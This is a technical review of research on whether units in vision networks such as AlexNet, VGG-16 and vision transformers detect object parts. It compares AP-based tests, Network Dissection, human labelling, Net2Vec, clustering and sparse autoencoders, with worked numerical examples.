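A regressor then moves and resizes the box. Its 11 inputs are the peak's horizontal and vertical position and the nine feature-map values in the 3 by 3 square around it. It uses weighted sums of these to predict how far to shift the box in each direction and how wide and high to make it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a separate regressor for each pair of unit and part, using the peaks that fell inside a marked box for the part. They minimised the squared error of the predictions, giving stronger peaks more weight. If a unit always fires at the bottom edge of a wheel, a fixed correction is enough to locate the wheel, and they would count such a unit as a wheel detector.

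After removing duplicate detections, they counted a detection as correct if its intersection over union with a marked box was at least 0.4, and calculated average precision for each unit and part.

They also tested combinations of units, since one unit might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle. A combination's detections are those of all its members. There are far too many combinations of 256 units to try them all, so they searched with a genetic algorithm. It started with 200 random combinations of about five units each. In each of 100 generations, it favoured the combinations with the highest AP, mixed them and made random changes.

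### Thirty-four parts out of 105

The table gives the mean AP over all 105 parts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| AlexNet layer | Best single unit | Best combination | All units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 9.2 |

Without the regressor, the best single units in layer 5 averaged only 6.1. Combining units helped most in the top layer, but only when the algorithm selected them. Using all 256 units produced too many false detections. Combining the units that did best individually gave 18.8, slightly worse than one unit alone, apparently because those units tend to detect the same view of a part. More than half of the units the algorithm selected were not among the best individual units.

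AP varied widely between parts. With the best combination of units in layer 5, it was 72.3 for a horse's torso and 59.1 for a cat's head, but only 3.6 for a bicycle's chainwheel and 2.6 for a person's foot. A single unit reached 58.2 for people's heads, and no combination improved on it.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if its best layer-5 combination had an AP above 30. By this rule, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. They considered the cut-off generous, but it is arbitrary. When they instead required a combination to find more than half of a part's instances, ignoring false alarms, 71 parts passed. Many combinations evidently find most instances of a part but also fire often on other things, which makes them weak detectors.

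Larger parts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between average part size and AP. Some of this probably comes from the scoring. If a box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.82 for a part 100 pixels wide but only 0.33 for one 20 pixels wide. But bicycle and motorbike wheels and people's heads scored around 60, even though they take up only about a fifth of the object. In separate tests, the same researchers found that parts like these strongly affect the class score.

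The conditions favoured the network. The researchers gave it the object's location and measured AP on photographs from its training set, which also supplied the boxes for fitting the regressors. The first-layer results show how much these conditions can matter. A first-layer unit covers a square 11 pixels wide and detects little more than an edge or a colour, yet the best scores were 73.0 for the body of a bottle, 48.7 for a horse's torso and 43.1 for a cow's. Without the regressor, first-layer units scored zero for both torsos. This is probably because the regressor receives the position of each peak in a frame that the horse fills, so it can learn roughly where a torso usually lies.

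For at least three parts, an edge filter and a good guess about location could therefore be enough to pass the cut-off of 30. A score that rises from layer to layer is better evidence that units respond to the part itself. For people's heads, the best single unit's score rose from 6.6 in layer 1 to 58.2 in layer 5, and for bicycle wheels it rose from 14.2 to 57.1.

### Deeper networks and other training tasks

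Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained in other ways and on the deeper VGG-16. The table gives the mean AP of the best combinations. For VGG-16, whose convolutional layers are grouped into five blocks, the columns refer to the last layer of the third, fourth and fifth blocks.

| Network | Training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet, then finding objects | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
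| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Naming scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Finding objects only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, then finding objects | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

Training networks to name whole objects produced most of the part detection, and training them to find objects as well added only one point in AlexNet. The network trained to name scenes scored 18.1 and hardly improved from layer to layer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that networks learn parts to the degree that their task requires them. The comparison is consistent with this, but the object-naming and scene-naming networks were also trained on different photographs. The network trained only to find objects also did poorly, probably because it had far fewer training images.

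Depth by itself made little difference. VGG-16 had the highest score after being trained to detect objects, but with ImageNet training alone it scored slightly below AlexNet. Its third block scored low, perhaps because part detectors can still develop in the six convolutional layers above it.

Small parts don't always follow the trend. The best combination for a cat's eye scored 12.0 in AlexNet's second layer and only 5.6 in the fifth, where the receptive field is more than three times as wide.

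### Asking people about the same units

PASCAL-Part has no label for a car's door handle, so a unit that detects door handles would look useless in this test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also asked people what each of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer responded to.

For each unit and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten crops of that object to which the unit responded most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. The annotator decided whether the highlights covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten and, if so, named it and classified it as a semantic part, background or something else. Two expert annotators divided the resulting 4,096 questions between them.

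On average, 7% of the units, or about 18, responded to a semantic part of a given object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part, or several parts together. For 78% of the units, the annotators found nothing consistent.

The two annotators gave the same answer to 79% of the questions about the one kind of object they both judged. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call this high agreement. But "nothing consistent" was the usual answer, so two people choosing answers at random, each with its average frequency, would agree about 62% of the time.

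By the human test, 59 of the parts in PASCAL-Part emerged, compared with 34 by AP. The human test is easier to pass because it uses only a unit's ten strongest responses for each kind of object. If eight of them fall on cows' ears, the unit counts as an ear detector, even if it misses 200 other ears and often fires on hooves at lower strengths. AP counts all of those errors and also requires an accurate box. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had the impression that part detectors were common because they, too, looked at a few strong responses.

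Of the 34 parts that passed the AP test, only 24 also passed the human test. Four of the other ten were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names such as "back" and "belly". Another four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which are viewpoints rather than parts. The regressor can turn a response to the belly into a box around the torso, so in these cases the list of labels determined what the unit seemed to detect.

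The annotators also named 29 parts missing from PASCAL-Part, including the spokes, hub and tyre of a bicycle wheel and the neck of a bottle. Together with the 59, that makes 88 named parts, averaging about three units each.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues asked which of many visual concepts, if any, each unit matches best. They merged several collections of labelled images, including PASCAL-Part, into one called Broden. It has 1,197 labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and 234 of its classes are parts. The merged labels leave out which side a part is on and which object it belongs to. For example, a patch of black fur that PASCAL-Part marks as the left front leg of a cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

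The method labels a unit in six steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points smoothly.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, divide the total area that the marked and labelled regions share, over all images, by the total area they cover together.
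6. Give the unit the label with the highest score, provided that this score is above 0.04.

The method needs no boxes, regressors or training. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the different labels its units match, and they call this count the number of unique detectors.

The cut-off of 0.04 can't be compared directly with the 0.4 for boxes, because the 0.4 applies to one detection in one picture, whereas the 0.04 covers a whole dataset, including every instance the unit misses. If a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels and a concept also covers 0.5%, random overlap gives an IoU of about 0.0025, so a score of 0.04 is 16 times the chance level. It's still a weak match, because with equal areas a unit passes when about 8% of its marked area lies on the concept, so 92% of what it marks as "wheel" could be something else.

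Bau and colleagues checked the labels with online workers, who saw 15 highlighted images for a unit and decided whether a given phrase described most of them. For layer-5 units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones.

### Part detectors by layer, network and task

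*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, sorted the interpretable units of a scene-trained AlexNet by type. Few were part units, with none in the first two layers and 13, 17 and 16 in the third, fourth and fifth. The five layers had 2, 22, 109, 127 and 114 object units, respectively.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found something similar in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Its units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts two layers before the last convolutional layer, and 51 kinds of object and 22 parts in the last one. In these scene networks, the number of part detectors levels off or declines slightly just before the top.

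Among networks with the same training, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues point out that this measure can favour networks with larger layers, which have more units to match. When they tripled the number of units in AlexNet's fifth layer, the number of unique detectors rose, but a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little.

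Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, although the scene network scored low on PASCAL-Part. These results can both be right, because unique detectors include every type of label, and objects are by far the most common type in scene networks. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues gave no credit for detecting whole objects.

The 2017 studies also tested networks that had learned without human labels, for example by adding colour to grey photographs, putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in place, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors, few object detectors and some part detectors, including units for people's heads in the colouring and puzzle networks.

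The proportions were different in a network that generates pictures of kitchens instead of classifying photographs. In one of its middle layers, Bau and colleagues (2020) found 41 units that matched parts and 19 that matched whole objects.

### How thresholds and labels change the count

A unit's label depends on how much of its activity the researchers look at. Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold so that between 0.25% and 4% of positions counted as active. With looser thresholds, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. One unit that responded most strongly to horses and another that responded most strongly to paintings were both labelled as detectors of brown. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% missed some objects. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5% to show what each unit is most selective for. This is reasonable, but the label then describes the unit's strongest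 responses and may not fit the rest.

The same choice limits which concepts can pass. A unit marks 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept covering 12.5% of them can't score above 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, even if every marked pixel is correct. A concept covering less than 0.02% can't pass either. The exact limits vary because the calculation for a part excludes images with no part labels. Small, rare parts are the most likely to fall below the lower limit.

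Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, simulated a similar case with whole images instead of pixels. The concept appears in one image in 1,000, and the unit fires on 90% of those images but also on about 5% of the others. The IoU is only 0.018, so the unit would fail despite its high recall.

They also worked out how far a measured IoU can be from its true value because the dataset is finite. If n is the number of images in which the unit fires or the concept appears, and C is the number of candidate labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error for every label is below

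√(ln(2C/δ) / 2n).

Broden has an average of 854 examples per part. With n = 854, C = 1,197 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.08, twice the cut-off that Network Dissection uses. This is a worst case, and the real error is usually smaller. Network Dissection also counts pixels, which the formula doesn't cover. Even so, a part label with a score just above 0.04 should be treated with caution, especially if the part is rare.

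The list of labels matters as much as the threshold. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a program to label the images. To find more part units, they added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each kind of object to their list of parts. These halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts, four for each of 335 kinds of object. Some of the 22 parts found in VGG-16's last layer may therefore be halves that few people would call parts. The program also labelled parts inaccurately, with a mean IoU of only 28.8%.

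When a concept is missing from the list, a unit may stay unlabelled or receive the nearest available label. For example, Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet unit "chequered" where people saw windows. Each unit also keeps only its highest-scoring label, so a unit that scores 0.06 for "wheel" and 0.07 for "car" is counted as an object detector rather than a part detector.

### Rotating the units

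Even if a unit clearly matches a labelled part, single units may not be special. A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers at each position, which define a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units, which are other directions in this space, looked just as meaningful as single units when judged by the images that activated them most. If so, a unit's label would be of little interest, since any direction could have a similar one.

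Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes. Suppose one unit detects wheels, with output w, and another detects faces, with output f. A 45-degree rotation replaces these outputs with (w + f)/√2 and (f − w)/√2. For a wheel, with w = 1 and f = 0, the new values are 0.71 and −0.71. For a face, with w = 0 and f = 1, they are 0.71 and 0.71. The first new unit responds equally to both, so it is no longer a wheel detector. But the rotation loses no information, because subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 gives back w.

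Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both. When they retrained the layers above the rotated units, the network reached an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation.

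This is good evidence that AlexNet's units match human concepts much better than random directions do, and that the network doesn't need this match to classify well. Zhou and colleagues also show why looking at top images had suggested that units had no such advantage. The top images for one random mixture of units consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset the mixture matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

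### Several units for one part

A random direction is a weak baseline for comparison with a single unit, and Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for better directions in *Net2Vec*. They point out that a network might need far more concepts than a layer usually has units, so at least some concepts must be spread over several units.

One method gives every unit in a layer a weight for each of 682 Broden concepts, fitted on labelled training images. To find wheels, it adds up the "wheel" weights of the units that are active (above their thresholds) at a position, and marks the position if the sum is greater than zero. Suppose three units have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.9. If only the first two are active, the sum is 1.3 and the method marks the position. If only the first and third are active, the sum is −0.1 and it doesn't. The third unit might respond to plates, so its negative weight would help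 to stop the method from marking them as wheels.

On new images, the weighted combination in AlexNet's fifth layer had an IoU at least as high as the best single unit's for 75.7% of the concepts. In the simpler task of deciding whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image, it did at least as well as the best single unit for 88.1%. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training examples.

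The positions of parts were marked best using about 8 of the 256 units, and performance declined when more were used. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the decline to the difficulty of fitting many weights for small regions. The genetic algorithm had used 19 units per part on average, so both methods used a modest number of units for each part. Conversely, one layer-5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and was useful for recognising all three animals.

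Fong and Vedaldi looked at individual pictures as well as dataset totals. The best single unit for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many pictures of dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Their combinations of units usually still marked a sensible region, even on pictures where they performed relatively badly.

Each concept's fitted weights form a list of 256 numbers, so the lists can be compared. Those for "wheel" and "bicycle" were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 (1 means the same direction). A combination that marks wheels well may therefore be partly detecting bicycles, and the segmentation score doesn't fully separate the two.

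The results of Net2Vec and the rotation test are compatible. Single units match concepts better than random directions do, but a direction chosen using labels usually matches them better than a single unit does. Net2Vec has the advantage of fitting its weights to labels, so the weights show what someone can read from the layer, which isn't necessarily what the network's later layers use.

### Why the totals differ

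| Test | What it examines | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, AP | The best combination of units for each part | AP above 30 | 34 of 105 parts |
| The same, recall | The best combination of units for each part | More than half of the instances found | 71 of 105 parts |
| The same, people | Each unit with each kind of object | The same part in 7 of the 10 strongest images | 7% of units; 59 listed parts and 29 others |
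| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | Each unit over all images | IoU above 0.04 and a part as the best label | 22 parts in a layer of 512 units |

The figure of 34 out of 105 is a share of parts, while 7% is a share of units. Neither can be converted into the other, because several units can detect the same part and one unit can help to detect many parts.

The tests also differ in how they treat a unit that responds to several kinds of part. The annotators judged one kind of object at a time, so the AlexNet unit for cars' wheels, cows' legs and cats' paws could count as a part detector three times. The AP test for wheels uses only crops of vehicles, so it doesn't penalise the unit for firing on cows' legs. Network Dissection uses all the images at once and allows each unit one label. The unit's responses to legs and paws then count against the label "wheel", and it may not qualify as a detector of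 anything.

Incomplete labels can lower the count in both projects, because a unit that detects something unlabelled isn't counted. They can also raise it, because the regressor can make a belly detector count as a torso detector, and Network Dissection can assign the nearest label when the right one is missing. Asking people what a unit detects avoids a fixed list, but it has the same weakness as before, that the unit is judged only by its ten best images.

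The evidence suggests that some units in AlexNet and VGG-16, or small groups of them, detect certain large or distinctive parts fairly reliably, especially wheels and heads. But most of the labelled parts have no reliable detector, and most units don't match any of these parts.

### Labelling the units of transformers

Researchers don't seem to have repeated the PASCAL-Part test on the channels of vision transformers. Recent work on labelling units mostly replaces outlined regions with text, which allows far more labels but loses information about location.

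*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label 768 units in each of the 12 layers of four vision transformers. This method uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to choose from 20,000 common English words the one that best fits the images that most excite a unit. Colours dominated the first layer, textures were common in the early and middle layers, and objects and living things dominated the later layers. The order is similar to that in convolutional networks, although a transformer's design doesn't impose it.

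These results leave the question about parts open. The study sorts words into categories such as "colours" and "objects and machines", but has no category for parts. CLIP-Dissect also compares whole images with words, so if a unit's top images all show bicycles, it can't determine whether the unit responds to the wheels, the frame or the whole bicycle. The number of labelled units, about 310 to 330 per layer, doesn't measure how many are interpretable either, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept the units whose match was better than the average for their layer. That rule keeps a sizeable share of units even when the matches are poor.

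*SemanticLens*, another text-based method, does have categories for parts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives an example with three units for horns, which it groups under "head" and then "body parts". But the method's cut-off is a minimum similarity to a text label, so its counts aren't comparable with counts based on overlap.

Single channels may also be the wrong units to label in these networks. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters who didn't know which they were viewing found SAE features more interpretable than single channels in every layer.

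*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) uses a test closer to the PASCAL-Part one, with 2,840 outlined parts in 567 photographs of animals. It measures how well vision-language models can identify the part in a given patch of the picture. The test examines the patch's representation as a whole, so a good result could come from a few channels that each detect a part, or from hundreds that each contribute a little.

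## Parts found in patterns spread over many units

The AlexNet unit that responded to cars' wheels, cows' legs and cats' paws is a poor wheel detector. The network could still have a reliable signal for wheels if that unit and several others together take values that occur only when a wheel is present. Fong and Vedaldi used labels to find such combinations, so they could find only things that somebody had already outlined. Other researchers first looked for recurring patterns of activity, then checked whether these corresponded to parts.

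### More features than units

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. The layer can do this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of unit values, with directions that are not all perpendicular. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe this as efficient compression that makes single units uninterpretable.

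Suppose a layer has only two units, whose values can be negative, and has to represent wheels, heads and legs. The three features can be directions 120 degrees apart, with wheels at (1, 0), heads at (−0.5, 0.87) and legs at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we multiply each of the layer's two values by the feature's matching coordinate, add the products and apply a ReLU. When only a wheel is present, the reading for wheels is 1, and the sum for heads is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

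| Parts present | Layer values | Wheel reading | Head reading | Leg reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leg | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel and head | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both units are polysemantic. The second is positive for heads and negative for legs, so a gallery of its strongest images would show heads but not legs. The reading for each part is perfect when that part appears alone, but it drops to 0.5 when two parts are present, and the signals cancel out when all three are. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely active together. A horse's head and legs often appear in the same photograph but less often in the same small patch, so reading each position separately should reduce the interference. Parts can also interfere less in larger layers,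 since two random directions in a space of 1,024 units typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 here.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. In the earlier example, rotating a wheel unit and a face unit by 45 degrees produced a unit that responded to both, although the two units had only two features to represent. Chiaburu and colleagues also mention evidence that some concepts need several dimensions, or a curved region, instead of one direction. A method that looks for single directions would split such a concept into pieces.

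### Visual concepts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for parts by clustering. They ran cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle, such as cars, through a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. At its fourth pooling layer, each position in a photograph gives a list of 512 numbers, one per unit. They divided each list by its Euclidean length, so the clustering depended only on the proportions between units.

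Next they grouped the lists with k-means. This algorithm starts with a set of centres, assigns every list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps. After merging similar groups, they had between 176 groups (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes). They called these groups visual concepts and used no part labels to find them.

To test a visual concept as a part detector, Wang and colleagues measured how close the values at each position were to the concept's centre. A detection counted as correct if it was within a set distance of the marked part, for example 56 pixels in a crop whose shorter side was 224 pixels. The table gives mean AP from 0 to 100 for two sets of labels. PASCAL3D+ marks a few points on each vehicle, such as headlights and wheels. ImageNetPart, which Wang and colleagues made, covers most of the vehicle. The supervised classifier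 learned from labelled points.

| Vehicle | PASCAL3D+: best unit | PASCAL3D+: best visual concept | PASCAL3D+: supervised classifier | ImageNetPart: best unit | ImageNetPart: best visual concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 | 36 | 53 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 | 53 | 67 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 | 43 | 53 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 | 75 | 83 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 | 23 | 39 |
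| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 | 28 | 37 |

Visual concepts did better than single units for every vehicle, even though there were more units to choose from. For car wheels the gap was small (92 for visual concepts, 86 for single units), as one would expect for a part that single units already detect well.

The advantage depends on dividing the lists by their length. Without this step, the mean for cars fell from 48 to 35 with 512 unmerged clusters, slightly below the 38 for single units. Similar scaling made little difference to the single units. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the direction of the population's response, rather than its overall strength, carries the visual information.

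Many visual concepts responded to a part only from one angle. When Wang and colleagues divided the car photographs into five viewpoints and took the best result for each marked point, the mean rose from 45 to 67. Some of that rise comes from taking the best of five results.

The ImageNetPart scores are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues defined each part as a single visual pattern. Their 35 car parts include "front bumper and ground" and a slanting line along the engine hood. Such labels resemble recurring discriminative patches more than the parts people would list, so they suit a clustering method.

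There were at least four times as many clusters as labelled parts, and several clusters could cover different regions of the same part. Others responded to two or more parts that look alike, such as a car's side and front windows. Some represented background, including the sky behind aeroplanes and the tracks under trains. Judging by eye, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 70% of the clusters contained patches that looked much the same, compared with 30% of the units.

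### Constellations, frequent combinations and graphs

In *Neural Activation Constellations* (2015), Simon and Rodner still used single channels as part detectors, but chose them by the spatial arrangement of their responses. If one channel finds a bird's beak and another its wing, the positions of their strongest responses should stay in a similar arrangement across photographs. A channel that responds to random clutter won't fit this pattern. They adapted the constellation models of around 2000, replacing hand-designed patches with a network's channels, and used the selected locations to distinguish similar species without part labels. Wang and colleagues object that the method still assumes a single filter can detect a part.

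In *Mid-level Deep Pattern Mining*, Li and colleagues (2015) borrowed a technique that shops use to find products people buy together. They represented each image patch by its most active units, then searched for sets of units that were often active together, mostly in patches from one class. Suppose three units are highly active together in 200 patches, and 190 of those patches show buses. The rule that these three units together indicate a bus is then right 95% of the time. The search is designed to find patches that recur and help distinguish one class from others. Li and colleagues evaluated the patterns by using them to classify objects and scenes, which doesn't show how many of the patterns correspond to parts with names.

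Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, separated the patterns within each unit instead of combining units. A unit's feature map may have one peak on a horse's head and another on its neck, so they looked for up to 40 part patterns in each unit of four convolutional layers in VGG-16 and connected the patterns in a graph.

The program tells patterns apart by their location. Each pattern has a usual position and links to 15 patterns in the layer above. Suppose a head pattern usually lies at (50, 50), in pixels, and an ear pattern linked to it at (55, 30). If the program finds the head at (60, 40) in a new picture, the head has moved by (10, −10), so the program predicts that the ear will be at (65, 20). It combines such predictions from all 15 links. Then it multiplies the unit's response at each position by a bell curve centred on the predicted position, and assigns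 the ear pattern to the position with the highest product. Training starts with the top layer and works down, alternating between fitting the patterns to the images and adjusting their usual positions and links. The program assigns activity that fits no pattern to a separate noise category.

If a pattern always marks the same part of a bird, its distances from the bird's head, back and tail should vary little between photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation as a share of the image's diagonal. In VGG-16 it was 0.064 for the graph's patterns and 0.140 for whole units, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.085 and 0.133. The method has an advantage in this test because it is biased towards positions near an expected place. A detector that always chose the same point in the crop would also do fairly well if most birds had similar poses.

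Part localisation is a better test. Someone marks a part in very few images, and the program finds patterns near the marks and uses them to locate the part in new images. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, its average error was 0.086 relative to image size, compared with 0.233 for the best of the other methods. The error was 0.312 for a linear classifier using the network's later features and at best 0.413 for the object detector Fast R-CNN.

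On six kinds of animal from PASCAL-Part, the graph's error averaged 0.177, against 0.244 for the linear classifier. It ranged from 0.130 for cats to 0.258 for cows, where several other methods did better. These results show that units contain information about several parts that the position of their highest peak alone would miss. Fast R-CNN normally learns from many examples, so the comparison doesn't establish that the graph beats a fully trained part detector.

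### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each patch to one group, although a patch can show an eye, some fur and a shadow at once. An SAE describes the same patch as a sum of several features. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. If x is the list of values a layer gives for one patch, the SAE computes

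f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature in the dictionary. Multiplying a row by the layer's values is the same kind of dot product as in the example with wheels, heads and legs. The encoder's output, f(x), is a list of feature strengths. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec gives the direction for one feature. Adding these directions in proportion to the strengths gives x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x. The two b terms are learned constants.

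When the three directions are 120 degrees apart in both matrices and the constants are zero, a wheel alone gives strengths of (1, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is exact. A wheel and a head together give (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstruction is half as strong as it should be. Training can't fully fix this, because no encoder of this form can correctly read both each part alone and every pair of parts from a two-unit layer.

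Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up all the feature strengths, so it penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty also lowers the strengths of the features that the SAE still uses. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE would give the feature a strength of 0.9.

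A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each input. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the input using only the first part of its dictionary, at several cut-offs, which encourages the early entries to represent general features.

Many vision SAEs work on a single summary of the whole image, so their features have no location. Beattie and colleagues trained theirs on individual patches. They resized each picture to give 256 patches, and the vision transformer ViT-L produced 1,024 numbers for each patch. Applying the SAE to every patch gives 256 values per feature, which form a map over the picture, much like a unit's feature map. The map can show, for example, that a feature is active only on the three patches that cover a fish's eye. Attention limits what one can infer from the location, as it does for single channels.

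### Fish anatomy and butterfly wings

In a study published in November 2025 and since revised, Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the last layer of DINOv3, a transformer that learned from images without labels. The SAEs were trained on 100 million patches from ImageNet. To test the SAEs, the researchers looked for the feature that best matched each of the 151 classes in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects and surfaces. They compared the SAEs with k-means and two older ways of breaking data into components, principal component analysis (PCA) and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF).

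| Method | Mean AP | Classes with an AP of at least 0.3 | Purity of each feature's top 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Standard SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

Purity is the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that have the same label. K-means scored highest on purity but lowest on AP, probably because it spread each class over many of its 16,384 clusters, so each cluster contained mostly one class but missed most instances of it.

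ADE20K's classes are mostly whole objects and surfaces, so the test with fish gives more evidence about parts. Beattie and colleagues trained an SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on 4,600 others, in which people had outlined ten body parts. The best features had a mean AP of 0.543, and seven of the ten parts had a feature with an AP of at least 0.3. The parts illustrated in the paper include the head, dorsal fin and eye. Parts that covered more patches had higher scores, and rare parts were much harder to find.

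The fish results are good evidence that DINOv3's activations contain anatomical information that an SAE can separate without part labels. However, no method in the comparison used DINOv3's own channels, so the results don't show that SAE features match fish parts better than single units do.

Beattie and colleagues also used SAEs to find differences between two butterfly species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, which have evolved wing patterns so similar that experts rely on small details to tell them apart. For each SAE feature, the researchers took its highest value in each photograph and calculated how often a random *erato* photograph scored higher than a random *melpomene* one. They converted this frequency into a selectivity score, which is 0 if *erato* scores higher half the time, 0.8 if it does so 90% of the time, and 1 if it always or never does.

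In all three pairs of subspecies tested, the most selective feature matched a known distinguishing trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Between three and five of the five most selective features for each pair matched such traits. One co-author made these judgements, so they are less independent than the fish outlines. Still, the position of a red patch is a useful cue for recognition, whether or not the patch counts as a part of a butterfly, and the SAE found it without a label.

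### Matching features to annotated concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues wanted a test that trained SAEs pass and untrained ones fail. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on whole-image summaries from CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels were 312 bird attributes from CUB, such as a striped belly, and the names of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

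An SAE may split one concept between several features, so the matching program could use up to three features to represent each attribute. It picks the best feature, sets aside the photographs that feature explains, and looks for another that covers the rest, until adding one no longer improves the combined score. Suppose ten photographs show a striped belly. One feature fires on five of them and on no others, so on its own it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Another fires on four of the remaining five and on one bird with a plain belly. If a belly counts as striped when either feature fires, precision and recall are both 0.9. Groups of features matched the labels better than single features for every type of SAE.

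A feature that matches "striped belly" might instead respond to a background where striped birds are common. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one, or to remove one object from a scene. They checked the edited images with a classifier and by hand. After an attribute is changed, the features for the new attribute should switch on and those for the old one should switch off. If the new attribute's features switch on in 60% of the edited birds and the old one's switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2.

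For untrained SAEs and random activations, this score fell almost to zero, and the match with labels was also clearly weaker. Of three measures from earlier work, one barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, another did not distinguish them on the bird photographs, and the third scored the untrained SAE higher. An SAE can therefore do well on published measures without having learned anything.

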